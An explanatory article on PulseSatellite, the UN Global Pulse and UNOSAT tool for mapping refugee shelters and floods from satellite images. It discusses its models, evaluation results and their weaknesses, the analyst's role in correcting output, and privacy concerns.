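# PulseSatellite and UN Global Pulse's satellite imagery work with UNOSAT

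## PulseSatellite and how analysts use it

PulseSatellite is a web-based tool for interpreting satellite images in humanitarian emergencies. An analyst uses it to run a machine-learning model on an image, correct the model's output and retrain the model on the corrections. UN Global Pulse, which led the software work, built it with the United Nations Satellite Centre (UNOSAT), whose analysts make maps for aid agencies. The two bodies intended it for tasks such as counting the shelters in a refugee settlement or tracing the extent of a flood.

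### Two UN bodies and a slow manual job

UN Global Pulse began in 2009 as an initiative to promote the ethical use of data and artificial intelligence across the UN, and since 2022 it has served as the Secretary-General's innovation lab. It has offices in Finland, Indonesia, Uganda and New York. UNOSAT is part of UNITAR, the UN's training and research institute. UNOSAT has a mandate to give UN agencies satellite analysis and training on request, and to help member states with images of their own territory.

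Aid agencies turn to satellites because information from the ground is often poor. Roads may be impassable after a flood, and a survey team may not be safe in a war. Quinn, Nyhan and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Humanitarian applications of machine learning with remote-sensing data* that planners may have only eyewitness reports and informed guesses in the first hours or days of a crisis. A satellite can often supply a sharp image within days, if clouds don't block the view. Each pixel in such an image covers 50 centimetres of ground or less, which is enough to make out buildings and vehicles but not people.

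A person still has to interpret the satellite image. A refugee settlement may contain tens of thousands of structures. An experienced analyst needed several days to mark them one by one, and a second analyst then spent more time checking the result. Agencies use these counts to estimate how many people live in a settlement and what supplies they need.

PulseSatellite made flood mapping faster. Logar, Bullock and colleagues (2020) report in *PulseSatellite* that the earlier method took several hours, during which an analyst set brightness thresholds by hand and ran a series of image-processing steps. Software already did part of this work at UNOSAT, but according to an article on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information site, the remaining manual tasks limited how quickly each map could be made and how many maps one analyst could produce at a time.

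### What a model does, and how to score it

An image-recognition model is a program containing a very large number of adjustable values. People train it on images they have already marked with the right answers. The training software compares the program's output with those answers, adjusts the values to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Afterwards the program can process images that nobody has marked. PulseSatellite's shelter model outlines each structure it detects, while its flood model sorts pixels into flooded and not flooded.

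Such a model works best on images that resemble its training images. Rows of tents in a desert look little like improvised shelters on a savannah, and a different satellite, time of day or weather also changes the picture. Training a new model from scratch for every settlement would take far too many examples. Fine-tuning needs fewer because it trains an existing model further on a small set of new examples. A model trained only on earlier places is the base model, and the same model after fine-tuning on the new place is the adapted model.

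Suppose a settlement has 1,000 shelters and the base model marks 800 objects, of which 720 are shelters and 80 are other things, such as rocks and bushes. Precision, which remote-sensing specialists call user accuracy, is the share of the model's detections that are correct, here 720 out of 800, or 90%. Recall is the share of the real shelters that the model finds, here 720 out of 1,000, or 72%.

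The analyst now corrects the output in one part of the settlement, which contains 100 shelters, and fine-tunes the model on that part. In the rest of the settlement, which contains 900 shelters, the adapted model marks 900 objects and gets 855 right, so precision and recall are both 95%. The score must exclude the 100 corrected shelters because the model has already trained on them. The adapted model's total is exactly right because its 45 false detections cancel out its 45 missed shelters, so an accurate count can come from a map with errors.

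### From a counting program to a toolkit

The project started in 2017 as a program to find and count structures. It grew into a general toolkit, which the team launched in February 2020 at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in New York. Vacarelu and Logar's launch announcement, *UN launches PulseSatellite, a web-based tool to analyze satellite imagery*, listed three models. One mapped structures in refugee settlements and another mapped floods. The third measured roof density, and users could infer the type of neighbourhood from the size and spacing of the roofs. Users could also upload and share their own models.

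Commercial services already offered automated image analysis for a fee, but Vacarelu and Logar wrote that these often served specific uses or had no mandate to cover critical areas that mattered to the UN. They thanked the governments of the Netherlands and Sweden for funding PulseSatellite. Logar and colleagues also credited Germany and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation with supporting UN Global Pulse, and the Norwegian Agency for Development Cooperation with supporting UNOSAT.

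Accounts differ slightly on who could use PulseSatellite. Migration Data Portal's *PulseSatellite*, an early description, describes a beta version for UN entities and a plan to admit other humanitarian workers later. Logar and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was available to international and humanitarian organisations. Two years later, UN Global Pulse's *Inputs to UN-Space publication 2022* described it as open to other UN agencies. The same three models were active then, and UN Global Pulse was looking into using the shelter model with the World Health Organization to estimate populations for public health planning.

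It is unclear whether PulseSatellite still runs in 2026. The 2022 statement is the latest dated evidence that it was active, and there is no announcement of its closure. An undated UN Global Pulse project page, still online in August 2026, describes the tool in the present tense and mentions work to add damage detection through DISHA, a partnership led by UN Global Pulse that supplies AI tools to humanitarian agencies. But newer accounts of the satellite work leave PulseSatellite out. The DISHA chapters in *Scaling What Matters* (2026), UN Global Pulse's annual report for 2025, don't mention it, and the settlement-mapping tool in DISHA's *Our products* runs on Open Buildings, a Google model.

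DISHA has most likely taken over the shelter and damage work. The flood work is easier to trace, because UNITAR's *Satellite image analysis for disaster mapping* describes a later flood-mapping process that builds on PulseSatellite.

### One job from image to map

Suppose an agency asks for a count of shelters in a new desert camp. The analyst opens PulseSatellite in a web browser and loads a satellite image. The choice of image matters because the most recent sharp image of a remote place may be several years old, and the number of shelters changes over time.

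Next the analyst chooses a model from PulseSatellite's hierarchy, which runs from general to specific. A generic shelter detector is at the top, a version fine-tuned for desert terrain is below it, and a version for one particular camp is below that. For a new desert camp, the desert model is the natural place to start, but the analyst can pick any model.

The model then runs over the whole image without help. In experiments by Quinn and colleagues with the same type of shelter model, this took about 18 seconds per square kilometre on a single graphics processor. PulseSatellite shows the detected buildings in blue over the image.

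The analyst then corrects some of the small square tiles that the software divides the image into, deleting false detections and adding missed shelters. The analyst has to decide which tiles to correct and what counts as a shelter. The choice of tiles can affect how well the model adapts. Quinn and colleagues picked their correction areas at random, but suggested that a balanced selection of the settlement's different structure types might work better.

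The analyst then starts the retraining. In the 2018 experiments, an adaptation round took about 20 minutes on one processor, compared with two to three hours on four processors to train a base model. An analyst can therefore fit several rounds into a working day. After each round, the analyst looks at the new output and decides whether to correct more tiles or stop. Quinn and colleagues had no rule for how much correction is enough, so the process ended when the analyst was satisfied. They hoped later work would supply a rule.

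PulseSatellite scores the output as the work goes on, which helps the analyst decide whether the map is good enough to release. If it is, the analyst exports the detections. The adapted model remains available as a starting point for other camps. Several people in different places can work on the same image. Vacarelu and Logar stressed that users needed no data science training to improve a model.

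In 2020, PulseSatellite's web page relied on a fairly conventional set of servers hosted on Amazon's cloud service. A web server handled requests from the browser, and a database designed for geographic data stored the results and passed messages between the other servers. Servers with graphics processors ran and retrained the models, while others cut the images into tiles. The graphics servers supported several common machine-learning frameworks, which made it easier to add models from outside.

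### Why the designers kept the analyst

A tool that retrains its models on analysts' corrections is harder to build than one that only produces a map. Quinn and colleagues, from UN Global Pulse and UNOSAT, made the case for the extra work in a 2018 paper. They concluded that full automation was not yet practical for most humanitarian image analysis, and that models should assist analysts.

Much of Quinn and colleagues' case concerns how little detail the images show. An improvised shelter three metres across appears in a 50-centimetre image as a blob six pixels wide. If its builders used local branches and grass, it is also the same colour as its surroundings. Analysts have to reason from context to tell it from a rock, a bush or a small uninhabited structure. For instance, a shadow inside the walls suggests that the structure has no roof. The researchers saw no easy way to build that sort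 of reasoning into the detection models of the time.

That argument weakens as models improve, but the argument based on the harm errors can cause does not, or at least not in the same way. Agencies rely partly on these maps to decide how much aid a settlement needs, and Logar and colleagues warned that a false detection could endanger lives. Quinn and colleagues compared the work to medical imaging, where important decisions can also depend on small and indistinct features. But hospital scanners are carefully calibrated, whereas satellite images vary with the sensor, the climate and the time of day. Quinn and colleagues wrote that in some cases approximate results "may be worse than useless".

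If a model's precision and recall are too low, correcting its output can also be more work than starting from an empty map. In the made-up settlement above, the base model left 80 false detections to delete and 280 shelters to add. Quinn and colleagues considered false detections the greater nuisance, because the analyst has to identify each one and then remove it in the mapping software. They added that deleting them is discouraging because it feels like a step backwards. An analyst may therefore prefer a more cautious model, which misses more shelters but produces fewer false detections, to the one with the best score.

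Trust was another obstacle. Quinn and colleagues argued that analysts would adopt a model only if they knew how well it performed in particular situations, had time to get used to it and could use it within their existing routine. This is sensible, but it mainly addresses the problem of too little trust. The paper does not discuss the risk that analysts who have come to rely on a model will overlook its mistakes.

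Quinn and colleagues suggested evaluating the analyst and the model as a team, because some tasks that are hard for a machine are trivial for a person, and vice versa. Such a test would compare the finished maps, and the hours they took, with and without the model's help.

Neither paper compares how long analysts take with and without the tool. The 2018 experiments scored the model's detections against maps that analysts had already made. In 2020, Logar and colleagues gave accuracy figures and wrote that they expected the tool to cut analysts' time drastically. Migration Data Portal cites an estimate, from the people who started the project, of several days of expert work saved.

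### Correcting the model and releasing the map

PulseSatellite gives analysts two kinds of control. They can correct tiles, which changes the model and therefore what it produces for the rest of the image. They can also approve or withhold the finished map, which determines what an aid agency receives but does not change the model. A system could offer either kind of control without the other. It could retrain on every correction and publish its maps automatically, or it could use a fixed model and have a senior analyst approve or reject every map.

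A careless approval causes harm through only one map, but an analyst who repeatedly marks bushes as shelters trains the adapted model to make the same error. A colleague who later starts from that model may then repeat the error when mapping another camp.

PulseSatellite is designed so that the analyst corrects only some of the tiles, so nobody may have individually confirmed most of the outlines in a finished map. The decision to release the map therefore depends on the evaluation scores and how closely the analyst looks over the rest. In UNOSAT's manual routine, a second analyst did the quality control. Logar and colleagues say that "the analyst" decides whether to release the map and do not specify a second reader, though UNOSAT may well have kept its usual check outside the tool.

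## Counting shelters in refugee settlements

Aid agencies can estimate how many people live in a settlement from the number and size of its shelters. If a camp has 10,000 shelters and about five people live in each, it has about 50,000 residents. Even if the shelter count is exact, that estimate is 5,000 too low if the real average is 5.5 people per shelter. A satellite image also can't show whether anyone lives in a shelter. A survey team can check that on the ground, but Quinn and colleagues noted that such surveys are slow and costly.

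Small shelters are only about six pixels wide in such images, and a model that works well in one camp may do badly in the next. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Instance Segmentation* (2023), a later study of temporary settlements, still listed poor generalisation and the need for many labelled examples as known weaknesses of these models.

### How Mask R-CNN outlines a shelter

The 2018 experiments and PulseSatellite both used Mask R-CNN, a general-purpose model for finding and outlining objects in images. The software first cuts the satellite image into tiles of 300 by 300 pixels, each about 150 metres across. The model then processes each tile in several steps:

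1. A network called ResNet-101 converts the tile into numbers that describe local patterns, such as edges and textures. It had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, so it did not have to learn these patterns from shelters alone.
2. The model lays many overlapping rectangles of different sizes and shapes over the tile. It calculates which of them probably contain an object, and how to shift and stretch each one to fit.
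3. It assigns a class to the object in each box, with a confidence score.
4. It places a grid of 28 by 28 cells over the box and marks the cells that belong to the object. This gives an outline, from which an analyst can calculate the roof area.

Several boxes usually fit the same shelter, so the software keeps the one with the highest confidence score and deletes others that overlap it heavily. Where shelters touch, this can delete correct detections, a problem Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues (2021) noted for closely spaced buildings in *Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery*.

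### Testing on unfamiliar camps

Quinn and colleagues used 13 sets of images, eight from South Sudan, three from Iraq and two from Nigeria. One settlement, Doro in South Sudan, appeared twice, in images from 2014 and 2017. Analysts had already marked the structures with points, and the team traced 87,137 outlines by hand to train the model. The analysts' counts add up to about 101,000 structures, and the paper does not explain the difference.

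For each image set, the team trained a base model on the other settlements and tested it on all of the one left out. This simulates a case where images of a new camp arrive and an agency needs a count immediately. The team then fine-tuned the model on 10% to 50% of the left-out settlement and tested it on the rest.

A detection counted as correct if the intersection over union of its box and the true box met a threshold of 0.25. Intersection over union is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. With this threshold, a box for a shelter six pixels wide could lie three pixels to one side and still pass, but it would fail the threshold of 0.5 that many building studies use. The lenient threshold is reasonable for counting shelters but less so for measuring them.

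The main score was average precision, which summarises how precision changes as the model finds more of the shelters. A perfect model scores 1. Suppose a tile contains four shelters and the model makes five detections. Ranked from most to least confident, the first, second and fourth are shelters and the other two are mistakes. Precision is 100% after the first and second shelters. The model finds the third shelter on its fourth detection, so precision falls to 75%. It never finds the last shelter, which scores zero. The average precision is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69.

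The table gives the average precision for each image set, ordered by settlement density. The adapted models had trained on half of the settlement. Density is the number of structures divided by the mapped area, rounded.

| Image set | Country | Structures | Structures per km² | Base model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nyal | South Sudan | 5,249 | 97 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Ganyel | South Sudan | 3,415 | 120 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
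| Yida | South Sudan | 17,064 | 630 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Ajuong | South Sudan | 13,395 | 740 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Doro, 2017 | South Sudan | 12,819 | 1,600 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HTC | Iraq | 4,253 | 2,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Doro, 2014 | South Sudan | 16,463 | 2,100 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| K-18 | Iraq | 1,247 | 2,500 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Khaldiyah | Iraq | 3,844 | 2,600 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Ngala | Nigeria | 4,488 | 3,500 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
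| Muna | Nigeria | 2,822 | 4,000 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Juba | South Sudan | 11,096 | 14,000 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Wau | South Sudan | 5,177 | 40,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The mean rose only from 0.75 to 0.78, a small gain given that labelling half of a 10,000-shelter camp means labelling about 5,000 shelters. Results varied widely by settlement, rising from 0.78 to 0.92 in Khaldiyah but falling from 0.63 to 0.59 in Ngala and from 0.75 to 0.70 in Juba. Quinn and colleagues found that adaptation helped most where a settlement looked unlike the training images. In one tile from Doro, the base model missed several structures of a type found only in that settlement, but a model adapted on 10% of the settlement detected them.

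Some of these changes may have little to do with adaptation, because the test area also changed. The base model was scored on the whole settlement, but the adapted model was scored only on the half it had not trained on. If that half has neater rows of tents, the score rises even if adaptation did not improve the model. This problem is likely to affect small settlements most. Wau covers 0.13 square kilometres, or about six tiles, so its score of 0.39 before adaptation comes from about six tiles and its score of 0.47 afterwards from roughly three. A fairer test would have scored both models on the same held-out part of each settlement.

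Crowding hurt the model's performance in Wau, which averaged one structure for every 25 square metres of ground. Quinn and colleagues reported that the model had trouble separating structures that were close together or touching. They named Juba and Wau as the two lowest-scoring settlements, but in their own figures Ngala scored below Juba. Ngala was only moderately denser than Khaldiyah, so crowding can't fully explain the low scores. A lack of colour doesn't seem to explain them fully either, because the two best scores after adaptation came from camps with only greyscale images.

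Computing time was not much of an obstacle, as the model could process even Nyal's 54 square kilometres in about 16 minutes. The analyst's labelling is the slow part of adapting the model.

### The 2020 result

Two years later, Logar and colleagues reported a much better result for PulseSatellite. In what they called recent independent tests, adaptation raised "camp completion rates" from 77.3% to 94.7%, with a final user accuracy, or precision, of 94.4%. They did not define the completion rate, but it most likely means recall.

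On that reading, the base model would find 7,730 shelters in a camp with 10,000 shelters, and the adapted model would find 9,470. Since 94.4% of the adapted model's detections are correct, it would also make about 560 false detections. These would nearly offset the 530 shelters it missed, so its total of about 10,030 would be almost exactly right despite more than 1,000 errors.

Completion could also mean the number of detections divided by the true number of shelters. In that case the adapted model would make 9,470 detections, about 8,940 of them correct. It would miss about 1,060 shelters, twice as many as under the other reading.

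The paper is two pages long and omits most of the details needed to judge the test. Logar and colleagues don't name the camps or say how many there were, who ran the tests, how much of each camp the analysts corrected or how closely a detection had to match a shelter. They give user accuracy (precision) only after adaptation, so it is unclear whether it rose or fell. They also describe the result as in line with the requirements in the 2018 paper, but that paper sets no numerical requirement. *Mapping Refugee Settlements by using PulseSatellite* (2020), a note by the UN mapping group UN Open GIS, repeats the figures from Logar and colleagues, so it adds no independent support.

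The 2018 figure of 0.78 and the 2020 figure of about 0.94 are not directly comparable, because average precision covers the model's whole range of confidence levels, while the 2020 figures come from one finished set of detections. If completion means recall and the matching rules were the same, the 2020 scores imply an average precision of at least about 0.89. Only K-18 and Khaldiyah reached that level in 2018. The model may have improved, or the 2020 test may have used easier camps. Logar and colleagues piloted the tool in several settlements in Africa and the Middle East and still found considerable variation between images.

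### From Mask R-CNN to Open Buildings

DISHA's current tool, Refugee Settlement Mapping, uses Google's Open Buildings model. Sirko and colleagues, including John Quinn, who led the 2018 experiments, described the first version in 2021. They trained it on 99,902 satellite images from across Africa, a far more varied collection than 13 sets of camp images.

The 2021 model instead used a U-Net, a network that estimates for every pixel whether it belongs to a building. The software then grouped neighbouring building pixels into individual buildings. This avoids deleting overlapping boxes, but two buildings that touch can merge into one. Sirko and colleagues therefore shrank every building in the training labels by one pixel so that the model would learn to leave gaps, and enlarged the detected buildings afterwards. They also gave extra weight to pixels near the edges of buildings, which improved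 the results more than any other technique they tested.

The people who labelled the images still sometimes couldn't tell where one building ended and the next began, and they had a separate "dense buildings" label for such cases. The model also did worse in deserts, where roofs blended into the sand. The test images included settlements for displaced people, but Sirko and colleagues showed those results only as a curve. The 2021 results are also an imperfect guide to the current tool, because DISHA has since received a newer version that Google fine-tuned from its larger remote-sensing models.

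Speed is a strong argument for automation. According to DISHA (2026), the most recent effort to map 40 major settlements by hand took four to six analysts 14 months. At that rate, one team would need about 29 years to map the world's nearly 1,000 formal refugee settlements once. DISHA says the new tool takes minutes instead of months, though an analyst's checks would add to that.

UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, joined DISHA in July 2026 to test the tool and use it more widely. The World Bank and UNHCR's Joint Data Center describes the plan in *Automate and scale shelter detection using artificial intelligence and high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026). UNHCR will run the model on settlements in different environments and compare a sample of the output with manually labelled data. UNOSAT will help obtain the images and check the quality of the results. The work was still under way at the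 end of July, and the description gives no accuracy figures.

The plan also gives analysts a different role. It includes quality checks but does not mention retraining the model on analysts' corrections, which was PulseSatellite's main feature. This may matter little if the newer model works well everywhere. But the 2018 results varied so much from camp to camp that UNHCR should publish its scores for each settlement as well as the average.

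The effect of an error depends on how an agency uses the map. One intended use is to draw random samples of households for surveys, and Google's *How mapping the world’s buildings makes a difference* notes that UNHCR has already used Open Buildings data for this. A false detection wastes a visit, but a household in a missed shelter cannot be sampled at all. If the model mostly misses improvised shelters, the survey will under-represent the people who live in them, even if the total count is right.

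### Independent tests since 2025

Independent research suggests that shelters in crowded camps remain difficult to map. Ahn, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Reduced Accessibility to WASH Facilities in Rohingya Refugee Camps*, studied 33 camps in Bangladesh, where more than 1.1 million people live on 24 square kilometres. They had shelter outlines for only some of the images, so they trained one model on those and used it to draw rough outlines on the rest. A second model, Segment Anything, redrew the outlines. The team kept only the pixels that both models had marked and trained a final model on the result.

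This method did better than the six others tested, with 75.8% precision and 77.0% recall. Both figures are much lower than PulseSatellite's from 2020, but they measure shares of pixels, not shelters. If a model merges two adjoining shelters, it can get nearly every pixel right and still count one shelter instead of two. The dates of the reference outlines and the images also differed by up to ten months, so some apparent errors may be shelters built or removed in between.

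Sharper images can give better results. In *Mapping Refugee Camps with AI*, Gupta, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used aerial images of the Kakuma and Kalobeyei camps in Kenya and reached an intersection over union of 0.848 for buildings, compared with 0.692 in the Bangladesh study. The camps also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to sharpness alone. Gupta and colleagues also argued that existing building datasets concentrate on urban and semi-urban areas and serve refugee camps poorly.

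General tests of building maps may therefore reveal little about shelters. Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets*, compared seven products across 135 places and found that small outlines accounted for a disproportionate share of the false detections. But the comparison excluded everything under 20 square metres. A shelter measuring three metres by three covers nine square metres, and one for five people would cover 17.5 square metres at UNHCR's emergency minimum for hot climates of 3.5 square metres per person.

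### Privacy and the release of maps

A shelter map can show where a persecuted group lives, how quickly the settlement is growing and which parts are new, even though it doesn't name or show individual people. An armed group could use that information to plan an attack. Quinn and colleagues warned that vulnerable people are particularly exposed, and argued that experiments with such images should follow agreed ethical rules.

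Researchers can learn more from maps by combining them with other data. Ahn and colleagues used shelter outlines and population figures to calculate that living space in the Bangladesh camps fell from 8.52 square metres per person in 2020 to 7.33 in 2025. Gupta and colleagues trained models to identify roof materials, toilets and solar panels. UNHCR is developing a system called SocioSAT to estimate living conditions in settlements from satellite images. This information can help agencies direct aid, but thieves could use the same maps to find households with solar panels.

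Much of the shelter data is public. UNOSAT has published the locations of structures in most of the settlements from the 2018 experiments, and the Bangladesh study used shelter outlines that anyone can download from the Humanitarian Data Exchange, a website for crisis data. Bromley, Jauer and Matias wrote that UNOSAT publishes its damage assessments for non-sensitive areas and shares the others only with selected humanitarian staff. They did not explain how UNOSAT decides which areas are sensitive.

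Google takes a similar approach with its public building data. Google Research's *Open Buildings* states that the dataset omits sensitive areas, including conflict zones, to protect people at risk. South Sudan, the source of eight of the 13 image sets in 2018, is not among the countries covered, but Google does not explain individual omissions. Leaving a country out keeps the data from people who might misuse it, but it also denies aid agencies a ready-made map. An agency could instead run the model through DISHA and keep the result private.

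UNHCR plans to make the centre point of each shelter that the new tool detects freely available to the public. A centre point reveals less than an outline, but it still gives the shelter's location. The project description includes no rule for deciding which settlements to leave out.

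## Mapping floods from radar images

Mapping a flood is in one way simpler than mapping a camp, because the analyst or model only has to decide which pixels show water, without separating individual objects. But floods spread and recede within days, so a finished map can soon be out of date. In 2021, UNITAR reported that UNOSAT responded to about 17 floods a year and often delivered its maps within two days.

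### Why water looks dark on radar

The storms that cause floods also bring cloud, which blocks ordinary satellite images. Radar satellites work through cloud and at night because they send out microwave pulses and record the part that bounces back. UNOSAT's flood models use free images from Sentinel-1, a European Space Agency radar mission. Each pixel is 10 metres wide, 20 times the width of a pixel in the shelter images, but the images are still sharp enough to trace a flood.

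Calm water reflects radar pulses like a mirror. Because the satellite views the ground at an angle, the pulses bounce away from the satellite and the water looks dark. Soil, crops and roofs are rougher and scatter some of the energy back, so they look brighter.

*Fully Convolutional Neural Network for Rapid Flood Segmentation in Synthetic Aperture Radar* (Nemni, Bullock and colleagues, 2020) describes many exceptions. Dry sand, smooth roads and the shadows of hills can look like water, and waves and boats can make water look like land. In a flooded street, a pulse may bounce off the water, then off a wall, and return to the satellite, so the street looks bright. Dense vegetation can hide the water beneath it.

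Flooded streets are the most worrying of these cases because so many people live in towns. UNOSAT's *Satellite detected water extents as of 23 January 2026* (2026), a map covering Maputo and two provinces of southern Mozambique, carries a warning that radar may underestimate standing water in built-up and densely vegetated areas. During that flood, water reached the rooftops in parts of Maputo, according to *Flood in Mozambique* (2026) by the International Charter Space and Major Disasters, an agreement under which space agencies supply images after disasters.

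### Choosing a threshold by hand

UNOSAT's older method relies on the darkness of water. Software corrects the brightness values, reduces the grainy noise that radar produces and aligns the image with the terrain. The work then goes as follows:

1. The analyst samples pixels from an area that is clearly flooded and uses them to choose a brightness threshold. The software marks everything darker than the threshold as water.
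2. The analyst usually tries several thresholds, at five to ten minutes each, and compares the results with the image and with maps of existing rivers and lakes.
3. Filters smooth the edges of the water and fill small holes.
4. The analyst picks the best version, deletes false water such as hill shadows and fills the remaining holes.
5. The analyst removes the rivers and lakes that were there before the flood.

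No single threshold works everywhere. Suppose an analyst sets it at 0.05 on the radar's brightness scale, and wind has roughened a flooded field so that it measures 0.06. The map will miss the field. Raising the threshold to 0.07 would include it, but may also mark dry sand as flooded.

Two analysts can therefore draw different maps from the same image. To measure this variation, Nemni and colleagues had a random subset of the images reanalysed four times. The new maps differed from the archived ones by 5% on average, which the team treated as the minimum uncertainty in UNOSAT's maps.

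### How U-Net labels each pixel

PulseSatellite's flood model is a U-Net, and Nemni and colleagues tested the same type of network on a larger set of images. They cut each image into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, about 2.6 kilometres across. A U-Net passes filters of three by three pixels over each tile. During training, the filters come to respond to patterns such as an edge or a smooth dark patch.

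The network then shrinks the grid of responses by keeping only the strongest one in each small block, and applies more filters. After several rounds, each cell in the grid summarises a large part of the tile. This can help the network distinguish a flooded plain from the shadow behind a ridge, which may be equally dark but have different surroundings.

Shrinking the grid loses the exact position of the water's edge. The second half of U-Net therefore enlarges the grid in stages, and at each stage adds back the detailed responses that the first half saved while shrinking it. The network then gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be water, and the software marks pixels above a chosen cut-off as water.

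### What the 2020 tests found

Nemni and colleagues used 15 Sentinel-1 images, taken between 2015 and 2020, of floods in eight countries in Africa and Asia. These produced 58,128 tiles that contained some water. The training labels came from UNOSAT's own flood maps, made with the threshold method and cleaned by hand. Two analysts reviewed the whole set to make it more consistent. The team added rivers and lakes back to the labels so that the network would learn to find all water, and an analyst could subtract the permanent water later.

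The team trained the networks on 80% of the tiles, used another 10% to choose settings, and tested on the last 10%. It compared three networks: a plain U-Net, a related network called XNet that shrinks and enlarges the grid twice, and a U-Net whose first half had already been trained on ImageNet photographs. The baseline was an automated version of the threshold method.

The main score was F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and lies closer to the lower of the two. The baseline had 62% precision and 84% recall, which gives an F1 of 0.71. The team also reported the critical success index, which is the intersection over union of the water pixels in the model's map and in the label.

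| Test | Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Critical success index | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Test tiles | Automated threshold | 91% | 62% | 84% | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Test tiles | XNet | 97% | 91% | 91% | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Test tiles | U-Net | 97% | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Test tiles | U-Net with ImageNet training | 97% | 91% | 92% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Sagaing, all water | U-Net with ImageNet training | 99% | 93% | 97% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
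| Sagaing, flood only | U-Net with ImageNet training | 99% | 82% | 97% | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The test tiles came from the same 15 images as the training tiles, so the networks had been trained on other parts of each flood. For a harder test, the team ran its best network on a new flood in Sagaing, a region of Myanmar. This is better evidence of how well the network maps new floods, but it covers only one flood, and two of the training images also came from Myanmar.

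The flood-only result in Sagaing is the most useful for an aid agency, which already knows where the rivers are. If UNOSAT's map showed 100 square kilometres of flooding, the network would mark about 118, including 97 of those on the map. Nemni and colleagues suggested that floodwater may look slightly different from other water. Subtracting permanent water can also lower precision by itself. For example, a model might mark 100 square kilometres as water and get 93 right. If 60 of those 93 are rivers and lakes, removing them leaves 33 correct out of 40, or about 82%.

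### How much the scores mean

Accuracy, the share of pixels that a model labels correctly, is a poor measure here because most ground is dry. Water made up only 6% of the pixels before the team removed tiles without water, so a map showing no water would have been 94% accurate. Even on the test tiles, which were 16% water, such a map would have been 84% accurate.

This undermines the only score Logar and colleagues reported for PulseSatellite's flood model, an accuracy of "over 90%" on images from Bangladesh and Somalia. The automated threshold also reached 91% accuracy in the later test, although it was wrong about 38% of the pixels it marked as water. UNITAR's 2021 figure of more than 97% has the same weakness. In Sagaing, accuracy stayed at 99% while precision fell from 93% to 82%.

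The table lists a critical success index of 0.77 for the supposedly best network, which is inconsistent with its F1 of 0.92. The index equals F1 / (2 − F1), so an F1 of 0.92 implies an index of about 0.85. An index of 0.77 would correspond to an F1 of about 0.87, which would make this network the worst of the three. Its precision and recall support the higher F1, so the 0.77 is probably a mistake, or an average that the team calculated in a different way. The three networks performed so similarly that their ranking matters little.

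The baseline was also easy to beat because it applied one threshold to every image, whereas an analyst chooses a threshold for each image and then cleans the result. Nemni and colleagues mention a fully automatic radar method from 2016, but they did not run it on their images. Their test shows that a network does much better than a fixed threshold, but it is much weaker evidence that UNOSAT needed a neural network to automate the work.

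A more serious problem is that, as the paper states, nobody checked the labels on the ground. Precision and recall therefore measure agreement with UNOSAT's maps. If those maps omit flooded streets because radar rarely shows them, the network can learn to omit them too without lowering its score. Some of the errors attributed to the network may also be the analyst's mistakes.

Other researchers have partly solved this problem by checking radar maps against an independent source. *Towards global mapping of dynamic surface water extents using Sentinel-1 SAR data* compares its radar maps with 52 sharper optical images from around the world and reports 86% precision and 94% recall. These scores can't be compared directly with UNOSAT's because the places and the type of water differ. Clouds can obscure optical images, so this kind of check is hardest to do at the height of a storm.

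### The claimed savings in time and money

Nemni and colleagues estimated that the network cut the time needed to make one map from 7 hours to 1.5. Under the old method, an analyst worked for six hours and a senior analyst spent one hour on quality control. With the network, computers take about 25 minutes to download, prepare and process the image, and the senior analyst still spends up to an hour on quality control.

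The "fully automated" method cut the cost from $201 to $44. The team assumed that UN analysts earned $26 an hour and senior analysts $44, so the $44 covers only one hour of a senior analyst's time. They left out the cost of electricity, computing, administration and developing the model, which took 1,894 hours of processor time.

The estimate assumes an hour of cleaning for the automated threshold's map and none for the network's. But the network's precision on floodwater is 82%, so some of its maps will need cleaning too. If an analyst spends an hour on that, the total rises to about 2.5 hours and $70, which would still save almost two-thirds of the time and money.

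The paper also claims that each dollar spent on the network could "impact 360% more people". The team got this figure by dividing the 1,432,222 people affected in a severe flood scenario, based on Bangladesh in 2017, by the cost of each method. Because the number of people is the same for both methods, the 360% reflects only the ratio of their costs, about 4.6 to 1. The calculation shows that the network is cheaper, but not that it reaches or helps more people.

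The wait for a flood map also includes the time until the satellite next passes over. *Continuous Flood Nowcasting in South Asia* (Nazir, Gomathinayagam and colleagues, 2026) puts the interval between Sentinel-1 passes over the same place at 6 to 12 days. Saving 5.5 hours therefore matters less for how soon a single map is ready than for how many maps one team can make.

### Full automation or a check on every map

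The 2020 paper and PulseSatellite share several authors but give the analyst different roles. Nemni and colleagues called their method fully automated, with quality control "if needed". They suggested that a person could check a random sample of maps and that the model could be fine-tuned for places where it failed. PulseSatellite makes correction and retraining part of the analyst's normal work, because its designers thought errors were too dangerous to rely on a model alone.

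The main argument for automation is the volume of images. A computer can monitor flood-prone areas day and night and produce a new map whenever a satellite passes. If 20 images arrive in a day, spending an hour checking each one would occupy two or three senior analysts full time. An evaluation of UNOSAT's emergency mapping, published by UNITAR, found that demand was outpacing supply and that the staff's workload needed careful management.

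The EU's Copernicus programme already maps floods automatically. *The fully-automatic Sentinel-1 Global Flood Monitoring service* (Wagner, Bauer-Marschallinger and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, which avoids the limits of services in which people collect and interpret the images. The system combines three algorithms, which gives some protection against the faults of any one of them.

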